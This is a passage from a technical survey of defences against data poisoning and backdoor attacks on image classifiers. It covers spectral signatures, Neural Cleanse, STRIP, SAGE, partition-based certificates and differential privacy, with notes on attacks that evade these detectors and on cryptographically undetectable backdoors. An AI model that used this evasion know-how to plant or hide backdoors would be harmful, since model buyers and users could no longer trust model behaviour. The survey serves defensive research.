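- Training data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training.
- Robust training changes the training procedure so that a few examples have less influence.
- Model inspection decides whether a finished model is compromised.
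- Model sanitisation repairs a compromised model.
- Trigger reconstruction recovers the trigger from a backdoored model.
- Test data sanitisation checks or cleans the inputs a model receives in use.

The survey lists the first four for both backdoor and targeted attacks, and the last two for backdoors only. It marks trigger reconstruction as impossible against targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to reconstruct. For defences that work on test inputs, it records only that nobody had evaluated them against targeted poisoning. Some of these defences cut the trigger out of the input, which doesn't help if the attacker added nothing to it. Others compare the model's answers on several versions of the same input. Cinà and colleagues think these could also work against targeted poisoning, because a model that misclassifies one photograph gives implausible answers for inputs close to it.

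Even in the four shared families, most of the evidence is about backdoors. The survey counts around fifty defences tested against triggers pasted on as a patch, but cites only two that inspect or repair a model after an attack that uses no trigger.

### Poisons that stand apart in feature space

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from what a network does with a trigger. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training amplifies it in the network's features. Stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" should therefore lie some way from genuine speed-limit signs in feature space. The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisons:

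1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the features $R(x_i)$ of all images with that label and compute their average $\bar{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction, $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the limit, and retrain from scratch.

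The method works if the poisons are numerous and distant enough to determine $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisons among the images with a given label, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if their centres $\mu_D$ (clean) and $\mu_W$ (poisoned) satisfy

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

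If 10% of the images are poisons, the centres must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, the distance rises to 24.5σ.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images bearing a small mark, the trigger, to a class of 5,000. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's label to 89.8% of triggered images. The method removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and after retraining the rate was 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images and the same trigger, 57 remained, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Most other runs left few poisoned images or none. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, because natural variation between photographs hides the trigger.

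It also fails if the attacker keeps the poisons close to the clean images in feature space. Saha and colleagues tested it against their hidden-trigger attack. They made detection easier by searching only the class that contained the poisons and flagging 135 images when there were 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was a poison.

The condition also suggests that spectral signatures can catch some targeted attacks and miss others, depending on how many poisons there are and how the attacker made them. For a single feature-collision poison among 5,000 images, the guarantee requires a distance of about 173σ. Fifty poisons that all collide with one target would be easier to find, because they lie in the same direction from the average even without a shared trigger. Gradient-matching poisons, however, don't need to lie together.

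### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering uses the same features but divides the images into groups instead of ranking them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data and record the output of its last hidden layer for every training image. For each label, they compress each image's output to ten numbers and split the images into two groups with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm.

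K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable rule was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify the images left out. Let $l$ be the number of those images that get the label they carry, and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The group counts as poisoned if

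$$\frac{l}{p} < 1$$

If the group consists of stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new network will mostly classify them as stop signs, so the ratio will be close to zero. On handwritten digits, the ratio was at most 0.01 for poisoned groups and above 6 for clean ones. Another rule, which takes less computation, compares the sizes of the groups. The larger group contained at most 70% of a clean class, but 85% of a class in which 15% of the examples were poisoned.

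When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned 10% of each digit class, the grouping sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% when they grouped the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs with a Post-it-like trigger, or on film reviews with a made-up signature as the trigger. They could also repair a network by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and training it further. On digits, this reduced errors on poisoned data from over 30% to at most 1.6%.

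All these poisons had wrong labels and made up at least a tenth of their class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. (Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers and removed nearly all of the poisons when there were 500, so ranking may cope better than grouping.)

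The ratio $l/p$ is a test for wrong labels. If the poisons are clean-label photographs of dogs, a network trained without them will probably still classify them as dogs, so the group will pass. This weakness applies to backdoors as much as to targeted poisoning. A targeted attack with only one or two poisons is also harder to detect because k-means will usually split the class along some large natural difference, leaving the poisons grouped with clean images. Activation clustering would probably miss most targeted attacks for these two reasons, but neither depends on the lack of a trigger.

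### The smallest pattern that changes every label

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, need only the model and some correctly labelled images. Their method treats each label in turn as a possible attacker's label $a$ and searches for a small pattern that gives every image that label. The pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the colours cover each pixel:

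$$A(x) = (1 - m)\, x + m\,\Delta$$

The search minimises

$$L\left(f(A(x)),\, a\right) + \lambda\, |m|$$

over the clean images, where $|m|$ is the total size of the mask and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The program adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed limit takes a large pattern, but a pattern about the size of the trigger is enough in a backdoored network. Wang, Yao and colleagues look for unusually small patterns by comparing the pattern size for each label with the median across all labels. They divide the difference by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. If the median size is 80 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 12 pixels and one label needs a pattern of only 12 pixels, the score is $68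 / 17.8 \approx 3.8$. They consider a label infected if its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

All six backdoored networks in the main experiment scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, and one uninfected label in another network. The recovered patterns resembled the BadNets triggers and appeared in the same place. In two networks with a different kind of backdoor, the search found patterns that were much smaller than the original triggers and elsewhere in the image, but had the same effect.

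A recovered pattern also helps remove the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues added it to a fifth of a small set of training images, kept the correct labels and retrained the network for one pass. Attack success fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. In the four BadNets-style networks, the same retraining on clean images alone left attack success above 93%.

The comparison between labels has known weaknesses:

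- On 32×32 images of German road signs, it missed triggers larger than 14×14 pixels, or about a fifth of the image.
- It became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 sign labels had their own backdoors. A universal backdoor, which infects every label, should defeat it because no normal labels remain for comparison.
- If the trigger works on only one class of sign, the defender has to search every pair of labels. For 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.
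- The search assumes a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods fail to detect triggers that change the style of the whole image.

In all these cases there is still a shared trigger, and a better search might find it. Targeted poisoning has none, so even a better search would fail. The poisoned network differs from a clean one at the target input and perhaps its close neighbours, but the search tests other photographs with patterns pasted on. If both networks give those images the same labels, the search returns the same patterns for both. A mask that covers the whole image with the target photograph does exploit the poisoning, because it turns every input into the target and so gives it the attacker's label. But this is the largest mask possible, and the method looks for unusually small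 ones.

Wang, Yao and colleagues said that their definition of a backdoor excluded a single mislabelled photograph of a face. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) later ran Neural Cleanse on networks poisoned by mislabelling, feature collision and the two polytope attacks, and it detected none of them.

### Blending an input with other images

A deployed system can check each input as it arrives. *STRIP* (2019) blends the input with several clean images, one at a time, and measures how much the predictions vary. A stop sign without a trigger may be classified differently depending on the image it is blended with. If the stop sign carries a trigger, the trigger usually still works after blending, so the network keeps predicting the attacker's label.

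The measure of variation is entropy. For $N$ blended images $b_1, \dots, b_N$, with $p_c(b_n)$ as the probability that the network gives to label $c$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_c(b_n) \log_2 p_c(b_n)$$

With ten labels, an input scores about 0.11 bits if the network always puts 99% on one label and spreads the rest evenly. It scores 2 bits if the network divides its probability evenly among four labels. The defender measures the scores of clean inputs, sets a threshold near the bottom of their range and rejects any input that scores below it. In the original tests, with a threshold that rejected 1% of clean inputs, the defence let through less than 1% of triggered inputs.

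*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows how an attacker who controls training can defeat the check. The attack adds a term to the training loss that makes the scores of triggered inputs match those of clean ones, so no threshold can separate them. According to Cinà and colleagues' survey, published attacks designed with the defences in mind had broken spectral signatures, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP by 2022.

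STRIP also failed to detect any single-input attack in Zhu, Ning and colleagues' experiments. They explain that the target is an ordinary photograph, like the clean images around it. Another reason is that STRIP flags overly stable predictions, which triggers cause, whereas targeted poisoning should make a prediction fragile, as Schwarzschild and colleagues' mirroring tests suggest. A check for unusually fragile predictions might find a targeted input where STRIP can't be expected to, but it would raise false alarms, because many predictions on clean inputs near a decision boundary are fragile too.

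### Removing units that clean data leave idle

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repair a network without looking for the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found units in their BadNets that were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning takes the suspect network and a set of trusted clean images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record how active each unit in a late layer is.
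2. Remove the least active units first, and stop when accuracy on the trusted images has fallen by a set amount.
3. Retrain the remaining network briefly on the clean images.

In the best case, combining pruning with retraining reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.4 percentage points. The method includes retraining because an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that clean images also use.

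Fine-pruning works less well when the units that respond to the trigger happen to overlap with those used for clean inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it quickly reduced accuracy on their road-sign network. They then used the trigger pattern they had recovered to choose which units to remove. The 1% of units that responded most to the trigger were enough to set off the backdoor, but the researchers had to remove about 30% of units to disable it, which lowered clean accuracy by 5 points.

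A network can misclassify a targeted photograph without having any units dedicated to it. If the victim trained only the last layer, the feature extractor is identical to a clean model's, and the error comes from how the last layer weights ordinary features. Pruning can still correct the error by chance, since removing any unit shifts the scores a little, so how often it fails has to be measured. Zhu, Ning and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 networks that all misclassified their targets before the repair. The table gives the share that still misclassified them afterwards.

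| Attack | Layers the victim trained | Fine-pruning | Retraining on clean images | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Feature collision | All | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | Last | 51.3% | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Convex Polytope | All | 100% | 45.7% | 7.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last | 61.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All | 100% | 48.6% | 8.6% |

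Retraining on clean images helped mainly when the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the correct one. Fine-pruning did worse than retraining alone, which is odd because it normally includes retraining, so the settings probably affected the result.

### Searching a model for an exception

The last column of the table comes from Zhu, Ning and colleagues' own method, which looks for the damage that targeted poisoning should cause. They expect the decision boundary to bend around the target and form a small pocket where the network gives the attacker's label, even though the surrounding images belong to another class.

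For each pair of labels, the method picks five clean images that the network confidently assigns to the first label. It then tries to move their features so that the five points lie close together and still get the first label, but their average gets the second. If more than half of these attempts succeed, the method flags the network. To repair the network, the defender retrains it on a few clean images and the correctly labelled averages from the search.

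This method detected between 87.1% and 100% of poisoned networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, depending on the attack, and between 60% and 95% on a ten-class sample of ImageNet. These results show that model inspection can also detect attacks that don't use triggers. But Zhu, Ning and colleagues report detection rates only for poisoned networks. Unpoisoned networks also have small regions where they make mistakes, so without a false-alarm rate, a buyer can't tell how much a positive result means. They also argue that an attacker could hardly avoid creating a pocket, but they didn't test an attack designed to avoid creating one.

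### Recent results

Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process program code, where backdoors worked every time even with 1% of the training data poisoned. But *SAGE* (2026) argues that methods which start with no knowledge of the poisons tend to discard a lot of clean data. Methods that rely on a trusted clean set need someone to verify that set. In a study that *SAGE* cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons made by altering images. One detector that used 100 supposedly clean images did worse than chance when one of them was poisoned.

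*SAGE* instead asks the defender for a small set of training examples that an expert has verified, some as clean and some as poisoned. A feature extractor trained on other data measures how similar each remaining training image is to the verified ones. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and verified example $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if that example is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

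$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. With $\tau = 10$, one verified poison at similarity 0.9 and one clean example at 0.6, the estimate is about 95%.

*SAGE* found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting when tested on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It discarded less than 2% of the training data and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%. The tests also covered four clean-label backdoor attacks, including Narcissus. Only one competing defence had a significantly lower attack success rate, and it discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

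These are strong results for both kinds of attack, and they don't depend on a trigger. They do depend on somebody having already found a few of the poisons. That is plausible after an incident, when investigators can trace a wrong prediction back to its causes, but a developer who has no reason to suspect an attack won't have verified poisons to start from. (The next section covers filters that compare each image with its nearest neighbours, which need no known poisons.)

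### When detection is impossible

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can detect backdoors from the training data alone. Suppose a dataset contains five hundred photographs of cats in hats. An attacker may have added the hats digitally, or the cats may have been wearing them when they were photographed. The two datasets could be identical, and a detector must produce the same result for both, so it will either miss the attack or flag the clean dataset as poisoned.

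Detectors therefore rely on assumptions about how triggers differ from natural features. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisons lie apart from clean images in feature space. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is much smaller than any natural pattern with the same effect. Such assumptions can fail even when there is no attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that act as triggers in networks nobody had poisoned. When activation clustering was used to find images carrying these patterns, it rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets that contained triggered ones.

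Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by their measure of feature strength, than any other feature that appears equally often in the dataset. If so, poisoned examples improve the model's predictions on one another more than the examples in any other group of the same size do. To find them, the defender trains many models on random subsets of the data, estimates how much each training example affects the predictions on every other, and searches for the group whose members most improve predictions on each other.

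This would not help against a single poison, because there are no other poisons for it to support. Even when a targeted attack uses hundreds of poisons, they need to affect the prediction on an image outside the training data, and they can do that without helping the model classify one another. But the argument about identical datasets also applies to targeted poisoning. A few slightly unusual photographs of dogs labelled "dog" may be poisons aimed at one particular fish, or they may just be unusual photographs.

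A dishonest contractor can even hide a backdoor from someone who has the complete model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions based on cryptography. The first adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and an input that carries one gets the label the contractor chose. A buyer who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Each signature depends on its input, so copying it to another photograph doesn't work, and signed inputs share no pattern that a method like Neural Cleanse could find.

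The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network. Training these networks begins with drawing random numbers. The contractor follows the training procedure but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret structure, which lets the contractor change any input's label by altering the input slightly. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who only supplies training examples, because that attacker doesn't control the random numbers.

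## Protecting a single chosen input, and guarantees that cover both attacks

A developer who trains a model on data collected from strangers has more ways to defend it than someone who buys a finished model. But the developer doesn't know which input a targeted attack is aimed at, and one extra mistake barely changes the accuracy score, so the score is little help in judging whether a defence works. Geiping and colleagues contrast this with attacks on overall accuracy, where the defender can measure the damage and adjust the training until it shrinks.

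Vassilev and colleagues, in their taxonomy for NIST (2025), call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite the impossibility theorem for subpopulation attacks. They mostly recommend ordinary security measures, namely restricting who can change the training data, validating it, and recording where it came from. The only change to training they list is differential privacy, which can lower accuracy. They list many more defences against backdoors, but add that researchers designed most of them for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

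### Comparing each image with its neighbours

A feature-collision poison may carry the label "frog" while its features lie among those of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter that looks for this mismatch:

1. Compute the features of every training image with a trained network.
2. For each image, find the $k$ other images with the closest features.
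3. Drop the image if its label isn't the most common one among those neighbours.
4. Train on the images that remain.

If $k$ is too small, a poison's neighbours may be mostly other poisons with the same label. Suppose 50 poisons labelled "frog" surround one airplane. With $k = 101$, at most 49 of a poison's neighbours are poisons, so at least 52 are ordinary images, and most of those should be airplanes. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a $k$ of more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number but can choose a large $k$. On CIFAR-10, Peri and colleagues used 5,000, the number of images in each class.

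In tests on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all the attacks failed. Against the Convex Polytope attack, it removed nearly all the poisons and 4.3% of the clean images.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons pass the filter when they outnumber the training images from the target's own class. The filter is also weaker if the target belongs to none of the model's classes, because then no cluster of correctly labelled images surrounds the poisons.

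The filter has more trouble with poisons that don't lie near the target. In *SAGE*'s tests, each attack used 500 poisons. When pixel changes were limited to 8 levels, the filter found on average 34 feature-collision poisons and 19 gradient-matching poisons. With a limit of 22 levels, it found 115 and 56. The tighter limit probably keeps many feature-collision poisons from getting close to the target, so they stay among images that share their label. Gradient matching doesn't require poisons to be near the target.

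Geiping and colleagues also got poor results from the filter. Even when they gave it the exact number of poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 75% of trials in which the victim trained only the last layer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both designed for backdoors, stopped that attack in all 20 trials. These methods can evidently catch targeted poisoning when hundreds of poisons gather around one point.

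The neighbour filter did little against a clean-label backdoor. Geiping and colleagues put a 4×4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. The filter changed the attack success rate from 69.9% to 73.3% when the patch was a noise pattern, and from 79.7% to 77.0% when it was a browser logo. A photograph of a bird with a small patch still lies among photographs of birds, so its label agrees with its neighbours'. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" should be easier to catch, unless the feature extractor has also learned the trigger. In that case, it may group the triggered signs together, and their wrong labels will agree.

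### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion in which the developer trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels. Geiping and colleagues adapted it to poisoning. For each small batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into simulated poisons (three quarters of the images in the main tests) and simulated targets.
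2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label among the simulated poisons.
3. Run five steps of a known poisoning attack, altering the poisons so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Update the network on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their original labels.

The defender simulates attacks on randomly chosen targets, so they don't need to know the attacker's real target. The simulated attacks also have an advantage over a real one because they are crafted using the network being trained instead of a surrogate.

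The table gives success rates over 20 trials. The simulated and real attacks used the same method. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and trained the surrogate with it.

| Attack | Layers the victim trained | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, starting from a trained network | 80% | 0% |
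| Bullseye Polytope | Last | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last | 55.6% | 24.8% |

With only 20 trials, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate above 10%. But the defence also worked against attacks the defender hadn't simulated. When the defender used gradient matching for every simulation, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 3.3%. In a separate test, Convex Polytope's success rate fell only from 90% to 40%.

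Plots of the features suggest that the defence works because the defended network assigns the target's correct label to poisons near the target, as if the poisons' own labels were wrong.

Against gradient matching, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy more. In the last-layer test with Bullseye Polytope, it reduced the attack's success rate to 5% but also lowered clean accuracy to 77.8%, whereas training against poisons gave a 10% success rate and 88.6% clean accuracy.

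The defender has to assume a limit on how the attacker can change each image. The limit in these tests allowed faint changes to every pixel, which doesn't cover a visible patch. For patch backdoors, Geiping and colleagues tried computing the most harmful patch during training, but this barely helped. Pasting in pieces of other training images worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to about 26% for both the noise pattern and the logo. It took no extra time and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

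### Starting from a few known poisons

*SAGE* compares each training image with expert-verified examples. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. Its feature extractor is trained for the same kind of comparison on CIFAR-100. Training hides the labels of some images, predicts them from the labels of similar images, and adjusts the extractor to improve the predictions. *SAGE* then removes any image from the suspect data that it estimates is at least 50% likely to be a poison. Filtering 50,000 images takes four minutes.

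*SAGE* removes far fewer images than some alternatives. Gradient matching with changes of up to 16 levels succeeded in 95% of trials without a defence and 5% with *SAGE*, which removed about 900 images. EPIC, which filters out images with isolated gradients, also cut the success rate to 5% but removed more than 20,000 images. Between a third and a half of the images that *SAGE* removed from CIFAR-10 were clean.

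When the victim trained only the last layer, clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. For networks trained from scratch, it fell by about 5 points, which is suspicious because removing less than 2% of the images shouldn't reduce accuracy that much. In the same tests, accuracy fell about as much with the neighbour filter, which removed less than 0.5%. Perhaps the defended networks were trained with different settings from the undefended ones. If so, the settings may also explain part of the drop in attack success rates.

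*SAGE* weakened all four backdoor attacks in its tests but stopped none of them completely. Success fell from 91.2% to 13.1% for Narcissus, and from around 90% or more to between 27.2% and 46.2% for the other three, which carefully choose which images to poison. Contrary to the paper's introduction, a competing method, activation clustering, did much better against Narcissus without ruining clean accuracy. It reduced the attack's success to 4.3% with a clean accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 92.8% for *SAGE*.

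An attacker who knows about the method could make the poisons less alike, so that two known ones reveal little about the rest. The paper discusses this attack but doesn't test it. It also doesn't test what happens if the expert mistakes a poison for a clean image. The verified clean images need to cover every class. When the researchers picked them at random, the method discarded 1,500–2,200 clean images.

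### Splitting the data and voting

The evidence for these defences comes from tests against known attacks, and a better attack might defeat them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such proof for attackers who can add or remove arbitrary training examples. Their method has three steps:

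1. Divide the training set into $k$ parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all $k$ models and return the label with the most votes.

Because the rule doesn't depend on any other examples, adding a poison changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 34 votes for "stop", 10 for "speed limit" and 6 for other labels. Each poison can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two, so 12 poisons could at most produce a tie at 22 votes each.

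Labels have numbers, and a tie goes to the label with the smaller number. If that is "stop", 12 poisons can't change the result. If it is "speed limit", the guarantee covers only 11. In general, let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$ on input $x$. The number of changes that can't alter the result is at least

$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

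where the term in square brackets counts 1 if the rival label $c'$ has the smaller number and 0 otherwise, and the half-open brackets round down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. A certificate of 12 therefore covers 12 added poisons but only 6 altered images.

The proof still applies if the developer's data already contains poisons when the models vote, because it covers changes from poisoned data to clean data as well as the reverse. If the developer's data differs from the clean data by at most 12 changes, models trained on the clean data would have chosen the same label. That label could still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't change it.

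### Why the guarantee covers triggers but not most backdoors

The argument holds for any input $x$, whether it is a target that the attacker chose in advance or a stop sign with a yellow square. The models trained on unpoisoned parts were not trained on any of the attacker's data, so they vote on the marked sign as they would without the attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states one condition for backdoors, that the trigger must not fool models trained without poisoning. If the yellow square covers so much of the sign that these models misclassify it, the certificate only guarantees that they will still misclassify it after an attack.

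The budgets that the proof covers are small. Levine and Feizi report how many changes the method can tolerate on at least half of the test images while still labelling them correctly:

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
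| German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so large guarantees require many parts, which leaves fewer images for each model. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, so the winning label rarely leads by much.

A certificate for nine changes covers the targeted attacks that use one or five poisons, but not the 500 poisons of a typical gradient-matching attack or the 75 mislabelled images with which Turner and colleagues reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10. BadNets-style attacks on MNIST often poison 10% of the data, or 6,000 images, while the best certificate in the table covers 509. An attack that exceeds the certified number may still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

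A large certificate isn't evidence that the data are clean. If an attacker spreads 500 triggered poisons over 50 parts, each model trains on about ten of them and may learn the trigger. All 50 models could then label a triggered stop sign "speed limit", and the formula would certify this wrong answer against 25 further changes.

Levine and Feizi get much larger certificates against attackers who can change only labels. All the models can then share a feature extractor that learns from the images without labels. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, the method tolerates 392 changed training labels, with a clean accuracy of 89%. These certificates don't cover BadNets, which also changes the images.

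*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained stronger certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisons. For a task that needs 1,000 clean images, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate only around 50 poisons. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient models, so larger guarantees would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

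These certificates treat each input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poisons for each. That suits targeted poisoning, but a backdoor attacker must make one poisoned dataset work for many inputs. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change.

### Differential privacy

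Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but the same limit restricts an attacker. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from data $D$. The procedure is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every dataset $D'$ that differs from $D$ in one example and every set of models $A$,

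$$\Pr[M(D') \in A] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D) \in A]$$

To get a bound for $r$ poisons, apply this $r$ times. Let $A$ be the set of models that give the target input the attacker's label. If honest training produces such a model with probability $p$, then

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \leq e^{r\varepsilon}\, p$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, the bound is 2.7% for 10 poisons, 7.4% for 20 and 20% for 30. At 47 poisons it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also covers backdoors, because $A$ can be the set of models that misclassify a particular stop sign with a yellow square. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) points out that differential privacy directly covers examples that an attacker changes, deletes or inserts.

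In practice, the training program limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them, and the noise makes the model less accurate. To keep the factor $e^{r\varepsilon}$ at 2.7 against 500 poisons, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.002, which is far stricter than developers normally use. Geiping and colleagues tested noisy training against 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 69.8%, but the attack still succeeded in 85% of trials. The standard proof requires limiting each example's gradient, whereas Geiping and colleagues limited the gradient of each batch as a whole, so their experiment tested noise as a practical defence rather than the guarantee.

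### Covering the change to the input

A partition certificate compares the poisoned model's answer on a triggered sign with the clean model's answer on the same triggered sign. A user would prefer a guarantee that the poisoned model treats the triggered sign as a clean model treats the unmarked one. Writing $f$ for the poisoned model, $f_0$ for the clean model and $T(x)$ for the input with the trigger, the two guarantees are

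$$f(T(x)) = f_0(T(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(T(x)) = f_0(x)$$

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried to prove the guarantee on the right by adding random noise to both the training data and the test input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the noise is strong enough, it often hides the difference between a marked and an unmarked sign. The method was possible in theory but had limited effect, partly because every model was trained on a noisy version of the whole dataset, including all the poisons.

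*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combined the noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisons, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 90% of the time, so the noise mainly has to hide the trigger on the test input. The guarantee still covers only triggers that change a limited number of features. In the paper's tests on images and malware, its certificates were at least as good as earlier ones against attacks that leave the test input unchanged, and better against backdoors.

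*BagFlip* and the two partition methods still make up most of NIST's 2025 list of certified defences. The only other entry is FCert, which covers few-shot classification, where a model learns new labels from a handful of examples.

### When the attacker sees the test input first

Learning theorists have studied how well any method could do against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker sees the test input before choosing the poisons. They define the learner's error as the share of test inputs on which such an attacker can force a mistake.

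Suppose that some classifier available to the learner is always right. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that if the attacker can replace a share $\eta$ of the examples, the smallest error that the learner can guarantee is

$$\Theta(\eta \cdot d)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's classifiers are. It is the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring the constant, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can therefore force an error of around 1% when $d = 10$. With thousands of features, the same share could make the guarantee worthless. This is the worst case over all possible data, so a particular dataset may be easier to protect.

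The learner that achieves this bound also splits the data and takes a vote. It divides $n$ examples into about $7\eta n$ parts of $1/(7\eta)$ examples each and trains one voter on each part. The attacker can change $\eta n$ examples, so they can affect at most about a seventh of the voters. If $\eta$ is 1%, each voter trains on only about 14 examples.

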